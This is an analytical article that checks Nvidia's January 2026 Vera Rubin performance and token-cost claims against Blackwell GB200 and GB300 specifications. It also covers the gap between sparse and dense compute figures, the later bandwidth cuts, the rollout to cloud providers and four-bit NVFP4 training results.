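# Nvidia's Vera Rubin performance and cost claims versus Blackwell

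## What Nvidia announced in January 2026 and how to read it

Vera Rubin is a generation of data-centre computers for training and running artificial-intelligence models. The American chip company Nvidia launched it on 5 January 2026 at CES, the consumer electronics show in Las Vegas, as the successor to its Blackwell generation, and named it after the astronomer Vera Florence Cooper Rubin. The main product is the Vera Rubin NVL72, a cabinet-sized machine with 72 graphics processors. Nvidia made four comparisons with Blackwell:

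- Five times the compute for inference, which means running a finished model. In his keynote Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, promised "five times the artificial intelligence computing" of the previous generation for chatbots and other applications, as Business Chief (2026) reported in *Jensen Huang's CES Spotlight*. Nvidia's technical blog has the same figure as "up to 5x".
- 3.5 times the compute for training. This figure comes from the technical blog, *Inside the NVIDIA Vera Rubin Platform*, by Kyle Aubrey, Nvidia's director of technical marketing. Readers may meet it elsewhere as "about three times", but Nvidia's own specification is 3.5.
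- An "up to 10x reduction in inference token cost", in the words of the press release that Nvidia (2026) issued that day.
- A "4x reduction in number of GPUs to train MoE models", from the same sentence of the press release. MoE stands for mixture-of-experts, a type of model explained below.

For compute, the press release gives only the Rubin chip's peak inference speed, 50 petaflops, with no ratio to Blackwell. That comparison appears in the keynote and the blog.

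In Nvidia's press release, "up to" clearly applies to the tenfold cost figure. The summary is ambiguous about whether it also applies to the fourfold one, and further down Nvidia omits it, writing that Rubin "trains MoE models with 4x fewer GPUs". Later versions of the cost claim also omit "up to". According to Nvidia's account of the keynote, Huang put the cost of tokens at "roughly one-tenth" of the previous platform's, and Nvidia's product page now advertises "one-tenth the cost per million tokens" with no qualifier. Nothing in these later versions suggests a stronger result than the one in January, so the safest reading of all three is that one-tenth of the previous platform's cost is the best case.

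### What the machines do

A graphics processing unit, or GPU, is a chip with thousands of small arithmetic units that work in parallel. Engineers first built GPUs to draw images, but the chips also suit AI because a neural network spends most of its time multiplying large tables of numbers. Those numbers are the model's parameters, or weights. During training, the system predicts the next piece of a text, measures its error, adjusts the weights slightly, and repeats this over trillions of pieces. Inference then uses the finished weights to answer requests. The pieces, called tokens, average about three-quarters of an English word, and AI companies usually price their models by the million tokens.

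Inference has two stages that place different demands on the hardware. In prefill, the model reads the whole prompt. The GPU can process all the prompt's tokens together because they are available from the start, so its arithmetic speed limits how fast this stage runs. Nvidia calls this phase "compute-bound". In decode, the model writes its answer one token at a time. Each token depends on the one before, and the GPU has to fetch the model's weights from memory again for each one.

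As a rough example, a simple model with 32 billion parameters stored at four bits each has 16 gigabytes of weights. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, or 64 billion operations. By Aubrey's figures, a Blackwell GPU peaks at 10 petaflops (ten thousand trillion operations per second) in four-bit arithmetic and reads its memory at 8 terabytes per second. The arithmetic for one token therefore takes about 6 microseconds, while reading the weights takes 2 milliseconds, some 300 times as long. With a single user, the arithmetic units are idle nearly all the time, so making them five times faster would barely speed up generation. Faster memory would help. Aubrey gives Rubin up to 22 terabytes per second, which cuts the read to about 0.7 milliseconds, making it 2.75 times as fast. (Nvidia's product page has since listed 19.2, which would make it 2.4 times as fast.) In prefill,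 the arithmetic takes longer than reading the weights. For a prompt of 32,000 tokens, one 2-millisecond read serves every token, while the arithmetic takes about a fifth of a second even at peak speed.

Operators batch requests from many users, so that one read of the weights yields a token for each of them. This raises throughput, the total tokens per second across all users, but makes each user wait longer for the next token. The speed that one user sees is called interactivity, and it trades off against throughput on every system. Aubrey illustrates why interactivity matters with a reasoning model, which writes long private working before it answers. At 50 tokens per second, 8,000 tokens of output take 160 seconds. The benefit of batching is limited because each conversation has its own key-value cache, a record held in memory that grows with the conversation and must be read separately.

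Mixture-of-experts models add a third demand, on the links between GPUs. An older "dense" model uses every parameter for every token. A mixture-of-experts model divides much of the network into sub-networks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. This saves arithmetic and has let developers build much larger models for a given amount of computing, as Tom's Hardware (2026) explained in *Nvidia launches Vera Rubin NVL72 AI supercomputer at CES*. But the unused experts still have to stay in memory because the next token may need them. A trillion parameters at four bits each take up 500 gigabytes, and a Rubin GPU holds 288. The experts are therefore spread across several GPUs, and each token's data has to travel to the GPUs holding its experts and back, at layer after layer of the network. If the links are too slow, Aubrey notes, GPUs sit idle and the cost per token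 rises.

At least three GPU speeds matter here. According to Nvidia's January figures, Rubin has 5 or 3.5 times Blackwell's arithmetic speed, about 2.8 times its memory bandwidth and twice its link bandwidth. Which of these gains a buyer sees depends on the workload.

### The three racks

Nvidia addresses the link problem with the rack-scale system, a cabinet in which its own connection, NVLink, joins 72 GPUs so closely that software can treat them as one large processor. Three such racks matter for judging the January claims.

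The GB200 NVL72, the first of the three racks, has 72 Blackwell GPUs. The GB300 NVL72, also known as Blackwell Ultra, is a later, faster version with the same number of GPUs. The Vera Rubin NVL72 combines 72 Rubin GPUs with 36 Vera CPUs, general-purpose processors that supply the GPUs with data and coordinate their work. Nvidia also kept the rack's physical footprint the same. Since all three racks have 72 GPUs, a performance ratio per GPU is also the ratio per rack. The ratios per megawatt and per dollar can differ, because they also depend on how much power each rack draws and how much it costs.

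The size of Rubin's gain depends heavily on which Blackwell rack is the baseline. Nvidia's press release compared Rubin with "the NVIDIA Blackwell platform", which covers both the GB200 and the newer, faster GB300. The footnotes on the product page give the GB200 NVL72 as the baseline for the cost and training claims, and Tom's Hardware also gave the fivefold compute figure as a comparison with GB200. The gain over GB300 is smaller. When Amazon's cloud division, AWS, began renting out Vera Rubin racks, Buck (2026), Nvidia's vice president for large-scale computing, wrote in *NVIDIA and AWS Bring Vera Rubin to General Availability on Amazon EC2* that they deliver 2.3 times the GPU compute of Amazon's GB300 systems. A company deciding whether to replace its GB300 racks should start from a figure like that.

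Nvidia's product page claims a much larger gain, up to 35 times the throughput per megawatt for trillion-parameter models. That figure is for Vera Rubin racks paired with Groq 3 LPX racks, which are built around a chip Nvidia added to the platform in March. It was not part of the January announcement and does not show how the NVL72 performs alone.

### Two ratios and two outcomes

The fivefold and 3.5-fold figures are ratios of peak specifications, and anyone can recompute them from Aubrey's comparison of the two chips: 50 petaflops against 10 for inference, and 35 against 10 for training, all in Nvidia's four-bit NVFP4 number format. A peak is the fastest the arithmetic units can run when nothing delays them. No real model reaches it, so the ratios don't show what performance a buyer will get. The two ratios also use different counting rules. Nvidia marks the inference figure as sparse,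 which assumes that the hardware can skip or compress part of the work, and the training figure as dense, which doesn't assume this.

The tenfold figure for token cost and the fourfold figure for training are outcomes, so they look far more useful for a budget. They are also much harder to apply to other workloads, because Nvidia had to choose specific ones to get them. For token cost, it used Kimi-K2-Thinking, a trillion-parameter reasoning model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, with long prompts and long answers. For training, it used a ten-trillion-parameter model that has to be finished in one month. The ratios would differ with another model, prompt length or deadline. Nvidia also describes the training result as "projected" in its footnotes.

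The claimed tenfold and fourfold improvements are larger than the corresponding fivefold and 3.5-fold increases in arithmetic speed, so speed alone can't explain them. If the figures are right, memory, links or software must supply the rest, and the cost figure also depends on prices. Cost per million tokens is the hourly cost of a system divided by the millions of tokens it produces in an hour. If a new rack cost one and a half times as much per hour as the old one, it would have to produce fifteen times as many tokens to bring the cost per token down to a tenth. A claim about token cost therefore includes an implicit claim about prices. Nvidia's separate claim of up to ten times more tokens per megawatt concerns electricity and doesn't depend on what the racks cost.

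The "up to" in Nvidia's claim refers to the gain for services that need quick responses. Aubrey plotted the cost of a million tokens against response time for both racks, and the gap was widest at fast response times because Blackwell's costs climb steeply there. An interactive coding agent, which needs fast responses, might see something near the advertised gain. A company that processes documents overnight can accept slower responses and should expect less.

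### From "full production" to racks for rent

In January Nvidia also wrote that Rubin "is in full production", though the same sentence of the press release said Rubin-based products would be available from partners in the second half of 2026. The chips were what was in production. Huang said at CES that all six of the new designs were back from manufacturing partners, according to Bloomberg Law (2026) in *Nvidia CEO Says Rubin Chips Are on Track, Demand Is Strong*. Tom's Hardware reported that Nvidia expected to ramp up to volume production of complete racks in the second half of the year. On 25 February Colette Kress, the chief financial officer, told analysts that the company had shipped its first Rubin samples to customers, as SiliconANGLE (2026) reported.

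Huang repeated the production announcement in March and again at the Computex trade show in Taiwan, which led GamesBeat (2026) to end the headline *Nvidia Vera Rubin ramps into full production for fall launch* with the word "again". In its August results, Nvidia again described Vera Rubin as "now in full production". Deliveries are a better guide for anyone planning purchases, because the phrase was close to useless as a date.

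Those began around the middle of the year. On 17 June Mujtaba (2026) reported in *The World's Top Cloud Providers Are Now Getting NVIDIA's Vera Rubin NVL72* that racks were on their way to the large cloud companies. By 22 July they were running at CoreWeave, which rents out GPUs, and at Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure and Oracle, according to Mitchell (2026) in *NVIDIA ramps up Vera Rubin AI system for cloud giants*. Nvidia soon added Nebius, which had just received its first rack in Finland. On 21 July CoreWeave published what Nvidia called the first measured performance numbers from live hardware. Until then, outsiders had only Nvidia's own statements and projections.

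Roughly ten weeks passed between running a rack and renting it out. The first customer cluster at CoreWeave started up in early September, for Cognition, the maker of the coding agent Devin. On 1 October Patrizio (2026) reported in *CoreWeave brings Nvidia Vera Rubin, AI tools to its cloud services* that the racks were available in CoreWeave's cloud. The Russian trade outlet ServerNews (2026) wrote in *Google Cloud и NVIDIA запустят в ноябре инстансы на базе Vera Rubin* that Google planned general availability in Europe for November. AWS followed on 1 December.

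Huang resigned in November, and Kress presented the quarterly results as interim chief executive, as Wheatley (2026) reported in *Business as usual for Nvidia as it beats expectations*. Vera Rubin brought in $20 billion in the quarter that ended on 25 October, according to Shilov (2026) in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*. That was about a sixth of the company's revenue, though customers had been able to rent Vera Rubin for less than a month.

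## Checking the fivefold and threefold compute figures against the specifications

Nvidia's two compute ratios each divide Rubin's peak speed by Blackwell's, which is fair only if both peaks measure the same thing. Only the training peaks do. The mismatch between the inference peaks accounts for most of the gap between the claimed fivefold speedup and what a buyer should plan on.

A chip's peak speed depends first on the number format. With fewer bits per number a chip can multiply more numbers at once, at the price of coarser rounding. Three formats matter here: BF16, a 16-bit format long used for training; FP8, which uses eight bits; and the four-bit NVFP4, in which small blocks of numbers share a scaling factor. (Whether models stay accurate at four bits is a separate matter.)

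Peak speed also depends on whether the manufacturer quotes a dense or a sparse figure. A sparse figure counts skipped multiplications as done, so a chip that skips half of them and finishes in half the time has a sparse rating twice its dense one.

The table gives peak speeds in petaflops for a single GPU. Nvidia publishes most Blackwell figures per 72-GPU rack or per two-GPU module (a "superchip"), so those entries are Nvidia's numbers divided by 72 or by 2.

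| Per GPU | GB200 | GB300 | Rubin | Rubin vs GB200 | Rubin vs GB300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVFP4, sparse | 20 | 20 | 50 | 2.5x | 2.5x |
| NVFP4, dense | 10 | 15 | 35 | 3.5x | 2.3x |
| NVFP4, Rubin sparse against Blackwell dense | 10 | 15 | 50 | 5x | 3.3x |
| FP8, dense | 5 | 5 | 17.5 | 3.5x | 3.5x |
| BF16, dense | 2.5 | 2.5 | 4 | 1.6x | 1.6x |
| Memory size | 186 GB | 288 GB | 288 GB | 1.5x | 1x |
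| Memory bandwidth | 8 TB/s | 8 TB/s | 19.2 TB/s (22 in January) | 2.4x | 2.4x |
| NVLink bandwidth | 1.8 TB/s | 1.8 TB/s | 3 TB/s (3.6 in January) | 1.7x | 1.7x |

The Rubin column comes from Nvidia's current product page, where footnotes label the 50 petaflops as sparse and the other AI speeds as dense. For Blackwell, Nvidia lists two NVFP4 speeds for the GB200 superchip, 40 and 20 petaflops, which is 20 and 10 per GPU. On its page for the DGX GB300, Nvidia's own-brand version of the later rack, Nvidia explains that such pairs give the sparse speed first and the dense speed second. The chip research firm SemiAnalysis also lists GB200 at 10 petaflops dense. So the 10 in Nvidia's January comparison is a dense figure.

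The DGX page labels the GB300 rack's 720 petaflops of FP8 as "without sparsity", which appears to be wrong. The GB200 rack has the same 720 rating, so if that figure were dense, GB200 would run FP8 as fast as dense NVFP4, which uses half the bits. According to SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA GB300 NVL72*, FP8 speed is unchanged from GB200, where the firm puts it at 5 petaflops dense. The table therefore uses 5 petaflops per GPU instead of the 10 that Nvidia's label implies, which would cut Rubin's FP8 gain to 1.75 times.

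### Where 35 and 50 come from

The training claim holds for peak throughput, since Rubin is rated at 35 dense petaflops and Blackwell at 10. *Vera Rubin* (Chu, Patel and Nishball, 2026), an analysis for SemiAnalysis, traces the gain to three changes in the chip. Rubin has 224 processing blocks where Blackwell has 160, each block multiplies twice as many four-bit numbers per clock cycle, and the clock runs at 2.38 gigahertz instead of 1.90. Multiplying 1.4 by 2 by 1.25 gives 3.5. The absolute figure is also consistent with the specifications. Each block performs 32,768 multiply-and-add steps per cycle, and each step counts as two operations, so 224 blocks at 2.38 gigahertz reach 34.9 petaflops.

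Nvidia's fivefold inference claim compares Rubin's sparse figure of 50 petaflops with Blackwell's dense figure of 10. The gain is 3.5 times if both figures are dense and 2.5 times if both are sparse.

Readers in January had little chance of noticing that the 50 petaflops was a sparse figure. Aubrey marked it with an asterisk in his comparison table, but the note read only "Transformer Engine compute", after the part of the chip that manages low-precision arithmetic. A later version of Nvidia's table, which the hardware site Wccftech reproduced, had a footnote on the training speed but none on the inference speed. The current page labels the figure "Sparse specification". Nvidia also uses the 50 petaflops in a newer headline number, the 2 zettaflops (two million petaflops) it quotes for a 100-megawatt data centre. That is 40,000 GPUs at 50 petaflops each, and the dense equivalent is 1.4 zettaflops.

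### The case for counting the 50

Nvidia does have an argument for the mixed comparison, and it rests on how little use anyone made of the old kind of sparsity.

Nvidia's chips have supported "2:4 structured sparsity" since the Ampere generation of 2020. Two weights in every group of four must be zero, and the chip skips the zeros to multiply at twice the speed. Trained models don't come with zeros in this pattern, so developers had to force half the weights to zero and retrain the model to repair the damage. Accuracy often suffered anyway, especially in the smaller number formats. Chu and colleagues describe how programmers mostly ignored the feature. With GB300, Nvidia raised the dense NVFP4 peak by half and left the sparse peak unchanged, apparently because sparsity was so little used.

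Hardly any customer could use Blackwell's sparse figure of 20 petaflops, so its real ceiling was the dense figure of 10. Comparing Rubin's 50 with that 10 is reasonable only if Rubin's sparsity works on ordinary models without retraining, because both figures would then be usable ceilings.

In January, Nvidia called the new method adaptive compression. Aubrey described it as hardware in the Transformer Engine that raises NVFP4 speed "while preserving accuracy", and gave little detail. Chu and colleagues, writing in February, understood it as a harmless step in which the chip removes zeros already in the data without turning any other value into a zero. On that account, speed would depend on the workload, ranging from near 35 petaflops for data with few zeros to close to 50 for data with many.

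What Nvidia described in July is more aggressive. It again uses the 2:4 pattern, but on activations, the intermediate values that a model computes as it runs, and not on the stored weights. Nvidia's main example is attention, the step in which a model works out how much each earlier token matters to the current one:

1. The chip computes a score for every pair of tokens, in full.
2. As it stores the scores, it keeps two out of every four, with a note of their positions.
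3. It runs softmax, the function that turns scores into weights adding up to one, on the survivors only.
4. It multiplies those weights by the tokens' data and skips the missing entries. The output has the same shape as before, so nothing else in the model has to change.

Softmax is exponential, so low scores get weights close to zero, and dropping them often makes little difference. But if three scores in a group of four are high, the chip still drops one of the high ones. Ibarra, Shan and Nishball (2026), in *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72*, called discarding half the scores "not obviously free" and noted that Nvidia had published no accuracy data.

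In August, Nvidia presented benchmark results comparing sparse and dense computation at Hot Chips, a conference for chip designers. ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Rack at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) reports that the sparse results tracked the dense ones across the benchmarks tested. Nvidia also showed a pair of nearly identical images, which the site called "just one handpicked data point". Nvidia said that the method skips near-zero values throughout the model, not just in attention, that most models need no changes or fine-tuning, and that operators turn it on with a flag. These results are better evidence than Nvidia had offered before, but Nvidia chose the models and tests. An operator would want to see the same result on its own model at its own context lengths before turning the method on for customers.

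The size of the gain is also less certain than the label suggests. Doubling the multiplication speed should give a sparse peak of 70 petaflops, but Nvidia claims 50. The lower figure may allow for work that has to stay dense. A model that did 60% of its arithmetic at double speed would average 50 petaflops. In Nvidia's description of attention, the first of two multiplications stays dense. If the two are the same size, the pair runs only 1.33 times as fast as it would if both were dense, equivalent to about 47 petaflops. A model that can use sparsity in fewer places would gain less.

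Chu and colleagues reported that many machine-learning engineers doubted the new sparsity would work well, and thought it "very possible" that the 50-petaflop figure was pure marketing. That seems too harsh after August, but some doubt remains. Ibarra and colleagues noted that the results CoreWeave published in July don't appear to use the feature, because nobody had yet written well-tuned software for it. For capacity planning, 35 petaflops is the safer ceiling for inference as well as training, unless testing shows higher performance.

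### Gains in other number formats

Both headline ratios are for work in NVFP4. FP8 users get the same 3.5-fold gain on dense arithmetic. BF16 users get only a 1.6-fold gain, from extra processing blocks and a faster clock, because Nvidia doubled the width of its multiplying units for FP8 and FP4 but not for BF16. Those two changes alone would give a 1.75-fold gain, so Nvidia's BF16 figure of 4 petaflops may be rounded down or assume a slower clock. Chu and colleagues read this design as a bet that most training and inference will move to the smaller formats.

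A laboratory that still trains largely in BF16 should therefore not plan on a 3.5-fold gain. Rubin is also worse than GB200 for some scientific work. Its peak on ordinary 64-bit arithmetic, which physical simulations often need, is 33 teraflops (thousandths of a petaflop), compared with 40 for GB200, though Nvidia offers a way to emulate 64-bit matrix multiplication that is faster on Rubin.

Changing format and hardware together can make the new machine look better than it is. A team that moves from FP8 training on GB200 to NVFP4 on Rubin raises its peak from 5 dense petaflops to 35, a sevenfold increase. Switching to NVFP4 on its existing GB200 racks would have doubled the peak, so Rubin accounts for only a factor of 3.5.

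### GB200 or GB300 as the baseline

GB300 already provided part of Rubin's improvement over GB200, with 1.5 times GB200's dense NVFP4 speed and as much memory as Rubin. Rubin's dense NVFP4 speed is 3.5 times GB200's but only 2.3 times GB300's. The 2.3 figure matches Nvidia's own for the AWS racks. Even Nvidia's method of comparing Rubin's sparse speed with Blackwell's dense speed gives 3.3 times for GB300, not 5.

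For customers who use FP8 or BF16, the choice of baseline makes no difference to peak speed, because GB300 didn't improve either. The baseline can matter for attention, because the exponential calculations in softmax can hold up the rest of the chip, and GB300 had already doubled their speed per block per clock cycle. According to Nvidia, Rubin doubles it again for 16-bit numbers but not for 32-bit ones.

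GB200 may not have been a fair baseline in January 2026. Sales estimates from the research group Epoch AI suggest that buyers were already spending more on its successor, GB300. In the second quarter of 2025, they spent $16.5 billion on GB200 and $9.4 billion on GB300. GB300 then led by $23.4 billion to $13.0 billion in the third quarter and by $32.0 billion to $15.5 billion in the fourth.

These figures are in dollars, not chips, and a GB300 costs more than a GB200. Epoch AI's figures for performance per dollar imply that it cost about 13% more, assuming Epoch rated both chips on their dense NVFP4 peaks. On that basis, Nvidia sold roughly nine GB300s for every five GB200s in the last quarter of 2025. Most customers choosing between Blackwell and Rubin in 2026 would have been comparing Rubin with the GB300, so the GB200 ratios overstate what they stood to gain.

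Nvidia's choice of GB200 as the baseline still has some justification. GB200 was the first Blackwell rack, and comparing the first versions of two generations is a normal way to measure the improvement between them. GB200 also made up much of what customers owned. Epoch AI's quarterly figures through the end of 2025 add up to about $72 billion spent on GB200 and $65 billion on GB300. An operator planning to retire GB200 racks can use the GB200 column but should still use the dense row.

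The gap narrows further when power is taken into account. Chu and colleagues put Rubin's limit at up to 2,300 watts per GPU, while SemiAnalysis gives 1,400 for GB300. Based on dense NVFP4 speed at those limits, Rubin does about 1.4 times as much arithmetic per watt. Nvidia also offers an 1,800-watt setting that it considers more efficient. If the chip lost no speed at that setting, the ratio would be 1.8, so the true figure should lie between 1.4 and 1.8. This comparison covers only the GPUs, but it shows how much of the gain in peak speed comes from higher power use. That part of the gain doesn't help much if an operator is limited by electricity supply.

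### The bandwidth figures Nvidia lowered

The compute figures have not changed since January, but Nvidia has lowered two others. Aubrey and Tom's Hardware gave memory bandwidth per GPU as 22 terabytes per second in January, and it is now 19.2. NVLink bandwidth has gone from 3.6 terabytes per second to 3.

Nvidia lowered some of Vera Rubin's bandwidth figures in October. HardverFokusz.hu's *Módosultak az NVIDIA Vera Rubin specifikációi* (2026) found the reductions by comparing that month's documents with June's. Amir (2026), in *Nvidia forced to dial back key bandwidth targets on Vera Rubin hardware*, reported that Nvidia had "quietly edited" the specification sheet. PCWPlus.hu's *Az Nvidia csökkentette a Vera Rubin hivatalos sávszélességi adatait* gives the fullest comparison. For the whole rack, memory bandwidth fell from 1,580 to 1,400 terabytes per second and NVLink bandwidth from 260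 to 216. Memory size didn't change, and the bandwidth of the network connections leading out of the rack rose from 28.8 to 32.4.

Memory bandwidth fell more on the HGX Rubin NVL8, a server with eight GPUs, dropping 26% from 176 to 130 terabytes per second. That is about 16 terabytes per second per GPU, only twice Blackwell's figure, so the Rubin column in the table doesn't apply to this server.

Nvidia responded publicly to reports of the cuts, according to TecStudio's *Nvidia quebra o silêncio sobre specs do Vera Rubin* (2026). The most likely reason for the slower memory had been known since February. Nvidia first advertised 13 terabytes per second for Rubin at its 2025 developer conference. It then asked memory makers for chips much faster than the industry standard, to catch up with a rival product from AMD. Chu and colleagues reported that the suppliers were struggling to meet the request,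 and expected the first shipments to be closer to 20 terabytes per second than 22. Their estimate turned out to be right, or perhaps slightly high. They did not predict the NVLink cut, which slow memory chips wouldn't explain.

A lot of Nvidia's own material still has the old numbers. The company's July article on the Rubin chip gives 22 and 3.6, and its engineers presented 3.6 at Hot Chips in late August. Performance models based on those sources need updating.

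How much the lower memory bandwidth matters depends on whether arithmetic or memory is the bottleneck. A rough calculation gives the batch size at which the bottleneck shifts from memory to arithmetic. A four-bit parameter takes up half a byte and needs two operations per token, so each byte the GPU reads requires four operations for every token in the batch. GB200 can perform 1,250 dense operations in the time it takes to read one byte (10 petaflops divided by 8 terabytes per second), so it needs a batch of about 310 tokens to keep its arithmetic units busy. Rubin would have needed about 400 at January's bandwidth and needs about 460 now. GB300 needs about 470.

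With batches smaller than 310 tokens, memory limits all three chips, and Rubin is 2.4 times as fast as either Blackwell chip. Above 470 tokens, arithmetic limits all three, so the dense ratios apply, and Rubin is 3.5 times as fast as GB200 and 2.3 times as fast as GB300. Rubin's lead over GB300 therefore hardly depends on batch size. The calculation leaves out the key-value cache and assumes a model that uses all its parameters for every token. A mixture-of-experts model needs much larger batches to reach the arithmetic limit, because each expert sees only some of the tokens. NVLink can also limit its speed, in which case Rubin is only 1.7 times as fast.

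Nvidia's product page still advertises the tenfold and fourfold gains, although it lists memory bandwidth 13% lower and NVLink bandwidth 17% lower than Nvidia said in January. The company may have redone its projections and arrived at the same round numbers, but the page doesn't include enough detail to tell.

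## Whether models can run and train in four-bit arithmetic

Rubin reaches its peak of 35 petaflops only when both matrices being multiplied are in NVFP4, a four-bit format. A model that loses too much accuracy at four bits has to use FP8, which runs at half that speed, or BF16, which runs at about a ninth of it. Large models mostly work well in four-bit arithmetic if their developers keep some layers in higher precision. Small models often do much worse on hard problems and need extra training to recover.

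### How NVFP4 stores a number

A four-bit number has room for a sign and eight magnitudes. In NVFP4 these are 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6. Real weights and activations seldom fit this range, so they need rescaling before rounding, a process that engineers call quantisation. Nvidia set out the steps in *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025):

1. Find the largest magnitude in the whole tensor (the table of numbers to convert) and derive one 32-bit scale from it.
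2. Split the tensor into blocks of 16 neighbouring values. For each block, divide the largest magnitude by 6 and store the result as an eight-bit scale. The tensor's own scale keeps these block scales within the eight-bit range.
3. Divide each value by its block's scale and round to the nearest available magnitude.

Suppose the largest value in a tensor is 12 and the largest in one of its blocks is 2.7. The ideal scale for that block is 2.7 divided by 6, or 0.45. To store it, the software first multiplies it by 224, which is 6 times 448 (the largest value the eight-bit format can hold) divided by 12. That gives 100.8. The nearest eight-bit values are 96 and 104, so the stored scale is 104, and dividing by 224 again gives a working scale of 0.464. Six of the block's 16 values might come out like this:

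| Original | Divided by 0.464 | Rounded | Recovered value | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.7 | 5.82 | 6 | 2.79 | 3% |
| 2.3 | 4.95 | 4 | 1.86 | 19% |
| 1.1 | 2.37 | 2 | 0.93 | 16% |
| −0.7 | −1.51 | −1.5 | −0.70 | under 1% |
| 0.3 | 0.65 | 0.5 | 0.23 | 23% |
| 0.1 | 0.22 | 0 | 0 | 100% |

The largest value is stored accurately because the scale is fitted to it, while the smallest is rounded to zero. Small blocks limit the damage, since an unusually large value can only make the 15 others in its block less accurate. Errors of 20% in single numbers also do less harm than their size suggests, because each output of a layer is a sum of thousands of products, in which errors in opposite directions partly cancel, and the chip adds up the products in 32-bit precision.

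The block scales also take up memory. Every 16 values share an eight-bit scale, so each value takes 4.5 bits in total, and the 32-billion-parameter model from the earlier example would need 18 gigabytes instead of 16.

### Nvidia's training recipe

Training is a harder test than inference. Rounding errors can build up over hundreds of thousands of steps, and many of the gradients, the numbers that determine how far to adjust each weight, are tiny. In its 2025 paper, Nvidia trained a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens, mostly in NVFP4, and compared it with an FP8 version. The recipe has four parts:

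- About 15% of the linear layers, which do the large matrix multiplications, stay in higher precision. Most of these are at the end of the network. Attention, the embeddings that turn tokens into numbers, and the master copy of the weights stay in 16 or 32 bits as well.
- A random Hadamard transform, a reversible mixing step, spreads each outlier across 16 values before the chip computes the weight gradients.
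- Weights share scales in squares of 16 by 16. Training reads the weights by row on the forward pass and by column on the backward pass, and with blocks in a single row the two passes would round the same weight differently.
- Gradients round up or down at random, with the nearer value more likely. The 2.3 in the table, which scaled to 4.95, would become 6 about 48% of the time and 4 otherwise, so the errors average out.

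Nvidia removed these parts one at a time, and each removal raised the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token. When every linear layer was in four bits, training diverged, meaning the loss rose sharply instead of falling.

With the full recipe, the NVFP4 model's loss stayed within 1% of the FP8 model's for most of the run and finished slightly more than 1.5% higher. Benchmark scores hardly differed. The NVFP4 model scored 62.58% on MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test, against 62.62% for the FP8 model. It was slightly ahead in maths (86.9 against 86.2) and behind in coding (56.7 against 59.5), a gap Nvidia suspects was noise. Nvidia ran both finished models in BF16 for these tests, so the scores reflect four-bit training but not four-bit inference.

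A loss gap of 1.5% could still cancel a good part of the speedup. In the same paper, Nvidia trained an 8-billion-parameter model in NVFP4 and in MXFP4, an older four-bit format with larger blocks and coarser scales. MXFP4's loss ended about one percentage point further from BF16's, and it took 36% more training tokens to match NVFP4's loss. At that rate, closing a gap of 1.5 points would take over 50% more tokens.

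The gap in loss between NVFP4 and FP8 training looks largely reversible. When Nvidia switched the 12-billion-parameter model to BF16 for the last 18% of training, its loss matched the FP8 version's. Switching only the forward pass cut the gap to 0.5%, with about 6% of the total computation in higher precision. The title of Nvidia's developer blog post, *NVFP4 Trains with Precision of 16-Bit and Speed and Efficiency of 4-Bit*, fairly describes most of the benchmark scores but not the loss.

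### Larger runs in 2026

Nvidia has since used the recipe on two much larger mixture-of-experts models and released both openly. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes a model with 120 billion parameters, trained in NVFP4 for all 25 trillion tokens. By the end, 7% of its weight gradients were exactly zero, partly because four-bit arithmetic had rounded very small values to zero. In a test, switching to eight bits late in the run improved the loss but not the benchmark scores, so Nvidia stayed with NVFP4.

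The second model, in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), has 550 billion parameters and trained on 20 trillion tokens. For comparison, Nvidia copied the model at three points in training and continued each copy in BF16 for 74 billion tokens, rather than training a full BF16 version. The loss gap averaged less than 0.4%. This is encouraging, but the copies started from weights trained in four-bit arithmetic, so the test could miss lasting harm from earlier in the run.

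Training also diverged twice. Nvidia traced the first divergence, at about 8 trillion tokens, to a separate attempt to save time by adding up some gradients in 16 bits instead of 32. It never found the cause of the second, at about 16 trillion. Switching everything to BF16 didn't help, so four-bit arithmetic probably wasn't the immediate cause, though its use earlier in training could still have contributed. Nvidia went back to an earlier checkpoint, began lowering the learning rate sooner and shortened the run.

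Smaller studies have found larger loss gaps. *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining* (2026) reports a gap of 0.94% with Nvidia's recipe and 0.59% with an added correction. In *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (2026), Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues combined the best parts of several recipes and trained two models on a trillion tokens each. The gap to BF16 was still about 0.8% for a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model and 1.2% for an 8-billion-parameter dense model.

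Agrusa and colleagues, most of whom work at Nvidia, also tried their recipe with every layer of the smaller model in four bits. Training diverged after 300 billion tokens. They found that the ranking of recipes didn't settle until well past 150 billion tokens and that weaker recipes often looked better at first, so a laboratory can't approve a four-bit recipe based on a short trial.

The rule about protecting the last layers has at least one exception. *Dory1.0-4B* (2026) trained a small model from outside Nvidia for about 4.5 trillion tokens with its first and last layers in NVFP4, then finished in BF16. The model's design normalises its internal values, which may have kept outliers down.

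These Nemotron and Dory models are the clearest public examples of long four-bit pretraining. Developers of the leading closed models rarely disclose their number formats, so outsiders can't tell whether any of those models were trained this way.

### What the higher-precision layers cost

The layers that stay in BF16 considerably reduce Rubin's advantage, because Rubin improves so little on Blackwell in that format. Suppose 15% of a training run's arithmetic is in BF16 and the rest is in NVFP4. At the dense peaks in the earlier table, Rubin would finish 2.3 times as fast as GB200 instead of 3.5 times, and it would finish 1.9 times as fast as GB300. The BF16 layers would take up about 60% of Rubin's time.

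If those layers ran in FP8 instead, the gain over GB200 would return to a factor of 3.5. Nvidia's 2025 paper recommends either BF16 or MXFP8, a block-scaled form of FP8, for the sensitive layers at the end of the network. But Nvidia chose BF16 for the last 15% of the network in Nemotron 3 Super. A team planning a training run on Rubin would benefit from testing MXFP8 early, because much of the speedup depends on it.

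Real runs also spend time on work that four-bit arithmetic doesn't speed up. Blackwell's peak is at least four times as high in NVFP4 as in BF16, yet *Dory1.0-4B* reports an end-to-end speedup of only about 20%. That is what would happen if work that took less than a quarter of the original running time became four times as fast. A larger model should gain more because it spends more of its time on big matrix multiplications, but a budget based on peak ratios could still underestimate the cost.

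### Accuracy when the finished model runs in four bits

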